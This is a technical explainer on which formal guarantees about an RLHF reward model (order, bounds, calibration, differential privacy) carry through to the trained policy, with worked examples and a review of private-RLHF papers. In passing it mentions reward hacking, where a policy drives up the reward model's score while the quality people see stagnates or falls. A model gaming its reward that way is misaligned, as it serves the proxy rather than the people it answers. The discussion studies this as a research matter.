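# Which Formal Guarantees on a Reward Model Carry Through to the Trained Policy

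## Reward models, trained policies and what it means for a guarantee to carry over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. The reward model gives any prompt and answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers with high scores. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses actions, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

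A developer can prove things about a reward model that concern its training data (differential privacy, or the removal of deleted records) or its scores (robustness, calibration, fairness). Users, however, interact with the policy, which is a different model with different weights. A proof about the reward model also applies to the policy only if something in the training connects the two.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed separating learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. One can then ask separately whether each part is aligned with the user's intentions. They also listed formal verification and theoretical guarantees among five ways to build trust in the trained agent. That agent is the policy, so a guarantee on the reward model adds to this trust only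 to the extent that it carries over to the trained policy.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps, using figures from InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, which turns a program that continues text into one that responds to questions. They then collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train the reward model on the choices; InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts in this step. In the last step, the fine-tuned model answers 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Developers keep an unchanged copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, and the trained policy should not drift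 too far from it.

Comparisons contain no scores, so fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the margin, the reward of A minus the reward of B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Its input here is the margin, which is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.731 and a margin of 3 gives 0.953. The reward model is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(margin) over the pairs.

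Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. A reward of 4.2 is therefore high or low only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and a certificate about absolute scores is useful only for what it implies about margins.

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also describes checks against a known solution, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which split the quality of an answer into explicit criteria for a language model to grade. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses a single objective for human-preference rewards and checkable ones, because they differ only in where the reward comes from. The developer who trains the policy does not always train the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*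 (2025) treats choosing a publicly available reward model as an ordinary variant of the training recipe, and in that case any certificate has to be supplied with the model.

### What policy training aims at

Training on reward alone would let the policy abandon sensible text for whatever happens to score well. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt, the aim is to find the policy π that maximizes

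Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and π₀ is the reference policy. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is zero only when the two distributions agree. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a small β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

This problem has an exact solution, the KL-regularized optimum:

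πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, rearrange the formula to give the reward, r(y) = β log(πᵦ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The reference policy cancels, and what remains is

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ πᵦ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals πᵦ, so πᵦ is the unique best policy. Lambert gives this argument line by line. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's answers, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

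Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z, which leaves something easier to use:

πᵦ(A)/πᵦ(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

The policy's odds between two answers are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the exponential of the difference in their rewards divided by β. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference policy supports. An answer that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

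A run can optimize more strongly than its stated β implies, because some developers reset the reference policy to the current policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In its experiments, the reward model's scores matched this equivalence, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β. Two runs with the same theoretical optimum can therefore end at different policies.

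### How developers approximate the optimum

Nobody samples from πᵦ directly when the answers are long texts, because the sum Z runs over every possible answer. Cho and Sun (2026) give this as the reason practical methods only approximate the optimum, in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in small steps. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and each answer receives a reward equal to the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts this reward. Training makes answers with a higher reward than predicted more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule stops the update for any probability that has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

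Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, eight in the runs of *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026). Each answer's advantage, the number that determines whether it becomes more or less likely, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of this division, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages practically the same, whereas it changes πᵦ exactly as dividing β by ten would. Some recent runs, including those in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), omit the division.

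The penalty also varies in practice. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* sets β to 0.04. *Right in the Right Way* uses no penalty for bug fixing and 0.001 for story generation, where Llama models did not train stably without one. These values are not strictly comparable, since β's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. *Aryabhata 2* drops the penalty because the policy and the reference policy together did not fit in the memory of two processors. A theorem that starts from πᵦ does not apply to a run without a penalty.

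A result about the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective may apply only loosely to a training run with a KL penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates for the exact objective. Rearranging that objective shows that a policy π falls short of the best possible value by exactly β KL(π ‖ πᵦ), where πᵦ is the optimal policy. At β = 0.001, a policy within 0.01 of the best value can still have a KL divergence of 10 from πᵦ, so its distribution over answers can be very different.

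Best-of-N draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derived the resulting distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. This probability depends on the rewards only through their order. The paper also showed that log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier work had treated as the exact divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy, is an upper bound and sometimes a very loose one.

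Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, so a developer has no intermediate model to certify.

### An example with two answers

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each of them probability 0.5. The reference odds are then 1, and the formula for the optimum shrinks to

πᵦ(A) = σ(margin/β).

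Let the margin be 1. At β = 1 the policy gives A with probability 0.731, which is also the share of people who prefer A under the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.1 the probability rises to 0.99995, so the policy gives B about once in 22,000 times, although by the reward model's estimate more than a quarter of people prefer B.

Beirami and colleagues use the same two-answer case for best-of-N. The method returns B only if all N draws are B, so it returns A with probability 1 − 1/2^N.

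| Probability of the better answer | Margin 1 | Margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.04 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.924 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 |

Shrinking the margin to a tenth of its size changes the KL-regularized optimum considerably but doesn't affect best-of-N, which depends only on the signs of the margins. A proof about the size of margins is therefore more useful under the KL penalty. The example also shows that the divergence bound can be loose, since the bound for N = 16 is 1.84 but the true divergence from the reference policy never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

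### What carrying through means

A certificate is a proved statement about a model or a training procedure, together with its assumptions and numerical parameters. A certificate on a reward model carries through if it implies a stated property of every policy trained against that model by a stated class of methods.

More formally, write C(ε) for the certificate with parameter ε, and Q(ε′) for the property wanted of the policy. The certificate carries through to Q if, for every reward model that satisfies C(ε) and every method in the class, the resulting policy satisfies Q(ε′), where ε′ depends only on ε and on quantities the developer knows, such as β or N. There are three possible outcomes:

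- **Unchanged:** ε′ equals ε, or the certificate has no parameter to lose.
- **Weakened by a known factor:** ε′ is worse than ε, but the developer can compute it, and Q(ε′) still rules something out.
- **Lost:** some reward model has the certificate, and some method in the class turns it into a policy for which Q fails at every useful value of ε′.

Suppose a developer has proved that A scores above B. The odds formula then guarantees that πᵦ favours A over B more than the reference policy did, at every β, so a certificate about order passes to the optimum unchanged. Suppose instead the developer has proved that all rewards lie between −M and M. Cho and Sun show that the probability of each answer under πᵦ then stays within a factor of exp(2M/β) of its reference probability. With two answers at rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the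 probability of B falls by a factor of about 11,000, so the bound is loose by only a factor of about two. At β = 0.001 the factor is exp(1000), which is too large to rule out any observable change, and without a penalty there is no factor to compute. The same certificate can therefore be weakened or lost, depending on which methods the class includes.

The class of training methods that a theorem must cover has become harder to specify. Lambert describes recent pipelines in which developers train several specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one final model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. A certificate on one reward model in such a pipeline covers only one of many influences on the final model. For the guarantee to apply to the model people use, the theorem must also cover the distillation.

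The property Q also needs thought, because some properties of a reward model have no obvious counterpart in a policy. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, while a policy takes a prompt and returns a distribution over texts. Calibration is one example. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs for which it predicts a 73 percent preference, people choose the favoured answer 73 percent of the time. A policy may give answer A with probability 0.99995, but that probability is not a prediction about people. The question of whether calibration carries through has no answer until someone decides which of the policy's outputs count as forecasts, and of what.

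### What a guarantee quantifies over

Guarantees on reward models range over different things, and this decides how policy training can undo them.

A data-influence guarantee bounds how much the reward model produced by a training procedure could change if a particular record in the dataset were different or absent. Differential privacy and certified unlearning are guarantees of this kind. They do not depend on the quality of the scores, so a procedure that ignores its data and returns random scores satisfies them perfectly. Policy training searches over answers and does not change the dataset, so the size of β does not directly affect the guarantee. Whether the guarantee carries over to the policy depends on whether any step after reward training reads the protected records again.

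A worst-case guarantee covers every prompt and answer in a stated set. For example, a proof might show that the score of every answer under 500 words is within 0.2 of its true value. Optimization, however strong, cannot find a larger error inside that set, but it can push the policy towards answers outside it. A small permitted error can also have a large effect on what the policy does, because the margin enters πᵦ through an exponential with β in the denominator.

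An average-case guarantee holds on average over a distribution of prompts and answers. The answers typically come from the reference policy, because those are the ones people compared. The purpose of policy training is to change the distribution of answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the case where no reward model in the chosen family matches human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the reference policy's answers is then generally not the one that best fits the later policy's answers. The two typically coincide only at the first training step. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people see stagnates or falls.

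An average over the reference policy's answers can quickly stop being informative as optimization gets stronger. Suppose a reward model is right about all but one in 10,000 of those answers, and that it scores each of the exceptions, which are bad answers, 1 point above the rest, which all get the same score. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives a bad answer about 0.03 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives one 69 percent of the time. Best-of-100 sampling gives one about 1 percent of the time.

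Theorists deal with this by assuming coverage, meaning that the reference policy's answers represent the trained policy's answers well enough. Cho and Sun assume that no policy under consideration gives any answer more than C times its reference probability. The average error under any such policy is then at most C times the average error under the reference policy. In the example with rare bad answers, C is at least 6,900 at β = 0.1, enough to turn an error rate of 0.01 percent into one of 69 percent. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyzes how well answers selected with an imperfect reward model do under the true reward, and its guarantees also depend on coverage by the reference policy.

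## Why differential privacy passes from the reward model to the policy

Preference data can be very personal. Cho and Sun give the example of a user who mentions being a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but these details together could identify the user. A developer who trains a reward model on such records and then trains a policy on that reward model may want to limit what the finished policy can reveal about any one record. Differential privacy expresses that limit in numerical parameters, which are the same for the policy as for the reward model at every β. The proof takes a few lines.

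### What an observer can and cannot learn

A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M(D) is the reward model produced by training on D. S could be, for example, the set of all reward models that score one particular answer above another. The randomness comes mainly from noise that the developer adds during training. When ε and δ are smaller, the two datasets lead to more similar results and the guarantee is stronger. The guarantee is a property of the training procedure rather than of any one set of weights, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished reward model.

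The meaning of ε is easiest to see when δ is zero. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who wants to know which of two answers a person chose. Seeing the algorithm's output multiplies the observer's prior odds by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 1, a belief of 50 percent can rise to at most 73 percent. At ε = 16, the odds can change by a factor of almost nine million, so the observer could become practically certain.

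Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, interpret the guarantee through statistical tests as well as beliefs. Suppose an observer tests whether the data contained a particular record, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, the definition implies that when the record is present, the test detects it at most 13.6 percent of the time.

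Differential privacy limits the extra risk that a person takes on by contributing a record, but it does not stop anyone from learning about people in general. In 1977, Tore Dalenius set the goal that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that a formal version of this goal is impossible to meet, and that even people outside the database can lose privacy. If a reward model trained on a clinic's data shows that patients prefer blunt answers, an observer may guess that a certain patient does too, but the observer could have made nearly the same guess if that patient had never taken part.

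δ allows rare failures, and these can be serious. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 32,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the values in Cho and Sun's language-model experiment, such a procedure would publish at least one record 27 percent of the time. The definition alone does not rule out this procedure, although Cho and Sun's noisy training does not work this way. In their theoretical discussion, they suggest a δ of at most 1/n² for n records, or about 10⁻⁹ here.

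### Why later computation costs no privacy

Post-processing a result means computing something from it without using the protected data again. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the standard textbook by Dwork and Roth, contains the theorem that post-processing preserves differential privacy.

Let f be a deterministic computation on the reward model, and let S be any set of possible results of f. Call T the set of reward models r for which f(r) lies in S. Then f(M(D)) lies in S exactly when M(D) lies in T. The definition holds for every set of reward models, including T, so

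Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If f also uses random numbers that do not depend on the data, this inequality holds for each fixed sequence of them. Averaging both sides over all sequences preserves the inequality, with the same ε and δ.

Policy training is a computation of this kind. It takes a reward model, a reference policy, some prompts and a random seed, and returns a policy. If the preference data enter only through the reward model, the policy is differentially private with the same ε and δ as the reward model. The proof does not depend on the number of training steps, β or the N in best-of-N, so it covers PPO, GRPO and runs without a KL penalty. It also covers whatever users later do with the policy.

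Privacy does not suffer even though a small β turns tiny differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. An example shows why. Suppose that 101 people choose between answers A and B, and A wins by 51 votes to 50. The developer sets the reward of A to its lead of 1 and the reward of B to zero. At β = 0.001 the policy practically always answers A. If one of A's voters had chosen B, the lead would be −1 and the policy would practically always answer B. An observer who knows the other 100 votes can therefore infer the last one from the policy.

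In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues matched the amount of noise to the largest change that one record can cause. One vote can change the lead by 2, so adding Laplace noise (from a two-sided exponential distribution) with scale 2 gives ε = 1. The noisy lead is then positive with probability 0.70 if the true lead is 1, and 0.30 if it is −1. An observer who sees that the policy always answers A can multiply the odds on the last vote by 2.3, within the limit of e^ε, or about 2.7. Lowering β further makes the policy's answer more certain, but it doesn't help the observer, because the noise has already affected which answer that is.

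If the developer also takes the reference policy's training examples or the prompts for policy training from the protected records, those steps are no longer post-processing and need their own privacy accounting.

### Adding the noise only to the reward model

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, each example contributes a gradient, which is the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD shortens every gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, so that no single example can move the weights very far. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. As a result, the model learns less from each example and ends up less accurate, as *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues,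 2025) describes.

*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early private RLHF pipeline that uses DP-SGD in supervised fine-tuning, reward training and PPO, with a separate part of the data for each stage. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, the PPO stage can treat the private reward model as if it were public. Cho and Sun use DP-SGD only for the reward model, so that step can use all the comparisons and no noise enters the policy's own weights.

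Their reward model is deliberately simple. A pretrained language model with frozen weights turns a prompt x and an answer a into a list of numbers φ(x, a), the features. The reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(x, a), and training adjusts only the weights θ. For one comparison, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is

−(1 − σ(margin)) × (φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)).

The first factor has a size between 0 and 1. If no feature vector is longer than L, the difference between two of them is at most 2L long, so the gradient is also at most 2L long. If a developer sets C to 2L, DP-SGD never shortens a gradient.

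Policy training has no such bound. Its gradients contain the gradient of log π(a), which equals the gradient of π(a) divided by π(a). This ratio can be very large when π(a) is very small. PPO's clipping rule does not limit the length of a gradient, so DP-SGD has to shorten gradients, which biases the training. Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias but increases the noise. In Cho and Sun's simulations with a strong KL penalty, private policy training became substantially worse as C rose from L to 4L.

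The advantage is less certain in the language-model experiment, which sets C to 1. The features there are a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, and a normalized hidden state of that size typically has a length of about 45 unless the developer rescales it. DP-SGD may well have shortened many of the reward model's gradients too.

When there are few possible answers, Cho and Sun compute the KL-regularized optimum exactly from the private reward model. For long texts, they use best-of-N. Neither step uses the preference data again, so the post-processing theorem applies.

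### How much quality the noise can cost

Cho and Sun also bound how good the resulting policy is. They write η for 1/β, so a larger η means stronger optimization. Their measure is the suboptimality gap: the best possible value of the KL-regularized objective under the true reward, minus the value that the policy achieves. With n comparisons and d features, the gap is with high probability at most of the order of

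ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²).

The first term would be there even without privacy, because n comparisons determine d weights only approximately. The second term comes from the noise added for privacy.

The proof shows that the gap is at most η times the reward model's squared error, averaged over the answers of a policy between the private one and the ideal one. The squared error of the weights θ bounds the squared error of the reward. Random sampling causes an error of about √(d/n) in the weights. The privacy noise causes an error of about √d/(nε), because it only has to hide one record among n. Squaring these two errors gives the two terms.

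The bound rests on four assumptions:

- The comparisons are independent, both answers come from the reference policy, and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- The true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.
- The features of compared answers differ in every direction, so that the data can determine all the weights.
- Coverage holds, with a fixed multiple of the reference probabilities as the limit.

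The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. If the true reward is nothing like a weighted sum of the features, the policy may perform poorly, but the same privacy guarantee still holds.

The bound as written understates the effect of privacy because it leaves out logarithmic factors. Its second term, which accounts for privacy, is the first divided by nε², so with 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5 it is 8,000 times smaller. In the theorem on private training that Cho and Sun build on, the missing factors are log²(n/δ) log(1/δ), or about 5,500 for this n and δ = 10⁻⁵. With them included, the second term is about 0.7 times the first.

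The bound also depends on the largest allowed reward. When margins are large, people's choices are nearly certain and reveal little about the exact size of the margin, so the weights are harder to estimate. Raising the largest allowed reward from 1 to 3 multiplies both terms in the proof by about 1,800. The multiple in the coverage assumption can also grow exponentially with η, so the gap may grow faster than the linear rate the formula suggests. The bound is much more useful for showing how the error changes with n, d and ε than for predicting its size.

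For fixed η, ε up to 1 and enough data, every differentially private procedure, including those that train the policy directly, has a worst-case gap of at least the order of the larger of d/n and d/(n²ε²). The proof of this lower bound uses d equally common prompts, only one of which is informative, and two possible worlds in which people prefer opposite answers to that prompt. If the preference is weak enough, the datasets from the two worlds differ in only about 1/ε records. A private procedure must then return similar policies in both worlds, so it will often favour the wrong answer in at least one of them.

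The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors once n exceeds about d/ε, but privacy is the larger source of error only when n is below about 1/ε². Both conditions can hold only if d is smaller than about 1/ε. With the roughly 2,000 weights in Cho and Sun's language-model experiment, ε would have to be below about 0.0005, but the experiment used values from 0.5 to 2. The matching bounds are therefore of little help in estimating how much error privacy adds at the levels developers are likely to choose.

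### Results on artificial data

In simulations, Cho and Sun set the true reward themselves so they could measure the gap. They compared their method with two baselines at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, using seven features and 30 runs per setting. One baseline, Private DPO, applies DP-SGD to the DPO objective. The other, Private RLHF, trains a private reward model on half of the comparisons and uses the other half for noisy, PPO-like policy updates.

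At η = 0.5 and n = 1000, the average gap was 0.024 for Cho and Sun's method, 0.059 for private RLHF and 0.270 for private DPO. The reference policy's gap was about 0.056, so private RLHF did slightly worse than no training, and private DPO's gap was nearly five times the reference policy's. The baselines used C = 2L and did better with a smaller C, so these figures are not their best possible results.

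Private DPO did better when optimization was stronger and there was little data. At η = 2 and n = 100, its gap was 0.176, compared with 0.323 for Cho and Sun's method. At n = 1000, Cho and Sun's method was ahead again, with a gap of 0.070 compared with 0.093. The table gives the share of runs in which the trained policy had a lower value than the reference policy.

| η | n | Private reward model only | Private DPO | Private RLHF |
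|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 1000 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 1000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum suggests an explanation. It multiplies the rewards, including any noise in them, by η, so a strong KL penalty (small η) dampens the reward model's noise before it reaches the policy. Noise in the policy's own weights isn't dampened this way, and it does the most harm when the best policy is close to the reference policy. A larger η amplifies the reward model's errors, which are large with only 100 comparisons. At that sample size, Cho and Sun's method usually produced a policy worse than the reference policy at all three values of η.

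### The test on a language model

The larger experiment uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset of dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Cho and Sun used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B-IT, with 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. Their private reward model picked the chosen answer in 58.9 percent of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and in 59.7 percent at ε = 2. Private DPO scored about 52 percent and private RLHF about 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

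These percentages measure different things. The reward model is counted as correct when it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The baselines produce a policy and no score, so they are counted as correct when the policy gives the chosen answer a higher total probability. Total probability favours short answers and reflects preferences inherited from the reference policy. By the odds formula, even the optimal policy for a perfect reward model gives the rejected answer a higher probability if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. A policy trained on Cho and Sun's private reward model might also have scored close to 50 percent.

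Cho and Sun did not train such a policy. They tested their own method only by ranking answers already in the dataset. The only policy in the comparison that learned from a private reward model is the private RLHF baseline, which used half the data for that reward model and also added noise to the policy updates. As Cho and Sun note, the methods differ in size. Their reward model has 2,049 trainable weights, while each baseline policy has 102,400.

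One example applies best-of-N with the private reward model to a prompt in which a user asks for a company founder's phone number. With two or four candidates, the selected answer was an invented number. With eight, 16 or 32, it was a refusal, which the data's labellers preferred. A single prompt cannot show how often this happens.

Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence that private policy training is difficult. They also applied DP-SGD to DPO on HH-RLHF, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they counted a success when training raised the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. This measure excludes any preference the policy had before training. Even at the weak privacy level of ε = 16, the policy succeeded on only 55 percent of pairs, compared with 64 percent without privacy. Changing the clipping threshold C from 0.1 to 100 did not clearly improve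 the result. When they protected only the person's choice and not the texts, their own method reached 63.6 percent at ε = 1.

### The same privacy, worse answers

In the example with 101 voters, the noise makes the policy favour the less popular answer 30 percent of the time. When that happens, every user gets that answer at β = 0.001, while at β = 10 the policy would usually stay close to an even split. The privacy guarantee is the same in both cases, but β determines how much of the noise users notice.

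Wu and colleagues trained policies with differentially private reward models, so their results show the effect on generated text. They trained GPT-2 models to summarize Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a separate reward model trained without differential privacy. Because they also added noise during supervised fine-tuning and PPO, the results do not isolate the effect of noise in the reward model.

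| Average reward of summaries | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO, ε = 1 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| After PPO, ε = 1 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| After PPO, ε = 4 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| After PPO, no privacy | 1.53 | 1.76 | 1.49 |

After PPO under the private reward model at ε = 4, all three models scored higher than their private supervised versions had at ε = 1, but still well below models trained without privacy. At ε = 1, all three models wrote worse summaries after PPO than before it, although the privacy proof applied equally in both cases.

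## What the privacy guarantee leaves uncovered

The post-processing theorem extends the reward model's privacy guarantee to the policy only if the protected records reach the policy through the reward model alone. Training pipelines can have several other routes from users' data to the policy, and noise in the reward model does not protect data that reaches the policy through them.

### Other routes from the data to the policy

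If a user's conversations are among the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the finished policy may reproduce them however much noise the developer added during reward training. The conversations can also affect the reward model if the developer builds it from the fine-tuned weights, as Wu and colleagues did. A request to delete such a conversation would apply to both models.

Policy training also needs prompts, which developers may take from users' logs. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with the reviews as the private data. The reward came from a public sentiment classifier trained on tweets. The classifier did not depend on the reviews, so it was perfectly private with respect to them (ε = 0). The reviews could still leak through the policy's own training, which used them for fine-tuning and as prompts, so that training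 needed noise. With that noise, GPT-2 Large reached an average reward of 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.32 without privacy. At ε = 1 it reached only 0.71, possibly because Wu and colleagues had tuned their settings at ε = 4.

Tuning can leak data too. Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints on private comparisons and releases the more accurate one. If one checkpoint leads by a single correct answer, changing one record can reverse the choice. Someone who knows the other records can infer that record from which checkpoint the developer released. This choice has no finite ε unless the developer adds noise to the accuracy counts. Choosing a checkpoint with public test data does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

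Trial runs on private data also use up privacy budget, even if each run adds noise. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) note that their stated ε leaves out the pilot runs used to choose their settings, and that this is usual in work on private fine-tuning.

Many developers collect feedback in several rounds. In each round, the current policy answers new prompts, people compare the answers, and the developer updates the reward model. A person who takes part in every round influences every version of the reward model, and the last policy may depend on all of those versions.

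### Adding up the stages

Suppose reward training satisfies ε = 2 and noisy policy training satisfies ε = 3, with δ = 0 in both. If both stages use the same records, changing one record can multiply the probability of a given reward model by up to e², and then the probability of a given policy by up to e³. The product is e⁵, so the two stages together satisfy ε = 5. The rule that the ε values add is called sequential composition.

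If the stages use disjoint records, changing a comparison changes the probability of any reward-training outcome by a factor of at most e², and doesn't change how a policy is trained on a given reward model. Changing a prompt affects only policy training, by a factor of at most e³. By parallel composition, the whole pipeline therefore satisfies ε = 3, the larger of the two values. In the worst case, an observer's odds change by a factor of about 148 with shared records and 20 with disjoint ones.

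*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for P stages that each satisfy (ε, δ). If the stages share data, the combined guarantee is (Pε, Pδ). A developer can avoid this increase by splitting the data between stages, but if the guarantee is meant to cover people, all of a person's records must go to the same stage. For a user with one comparison in the reward data and one prompt in the policy data, the combined ε is again 5.

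Over many rounds, simple addition overstates the cost, because the worst case is unlikely to occur in every round. The advanced composition theorem in Dwork and Roth's textbook puts the total for k rounds at

√(2k log(1/δ′)) ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

in exchange for an extra δ′ in the total δ. A hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 cost 10 by addition, but about 5.9 by this formula with δ′ = 10⁻⁵. For a few stages at ε = 2 or 3, the formula gives a larger total than addition and is no help.

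### Making every stage private

In October 2023, Wu and colleagues published their design, which adds noise in all three stages. For summarization, they used 100,000 examples for fine-tuning, 179,000 comparisons for the reward model and 200,000 prompts for PPO. They assumed each user contributes to only one of these sets, so the whole pipeline has the same ε as a single stage.

Adding noise only in the last stage is not enough for the analysis of DP-SGD to apply, even though only the final policy has to be private. The analysis assumes that a record affects only its own gradient, and only in the random batches that include it. The reward model scores every answer in every batch, so if it is not private, one changed comparison can alter all the gradients at once. Wu and colleagues left open whether some other method could work without a private reward model. They also had to limit PPO, which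 usually makes several passes over each batch, to one pass, because the standard accounting assumes a fresh random batch for each update.

Cho and Sun's decoupled method is simpler, but it is enough only when the fine-tuning data and the prompts are not private. Zhao and colleagues describe another alternative, in which the developer trains a text generator on users' instructions with differential privacy, then runs ordinary alignment on the synthetic instructions it generates. The later stages are post-processing, so they preserve the generator's privacy guarantee.

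Chen and colleagues keep the multi-stage design but replace DP-SGD with DP-AdamW, a noisy version of an optimizer that is common in language-model training. With Llama-8B and DPO at ε = 3, the average reward was 1.88, compared with 1.69 for DP-SGD. However, the privacy levels reported for these scores may not be accurate. At ε = 0, which permits no learning from the data, the DP-AdamW model scored 1.60, more than the 1.49 it scored at ε = 1. Chen and colleagues also say that their batch sampling limits the use of the moments accountant, a standard method for adding up privacy loss over training steps, but report using it in their experiments.

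### Labels, records and users

Differential privacy is defined over pairs of datasets that differ in one unit. The developer decides what counts as a unit, so the same ε can protect very different things.

| Unit | What differs between the two datasets | What the guarantee leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One choice between two answers | The prompt and both answers |
| Record | One prompt with its answers and the choice | Whatever a user's records reveal together |
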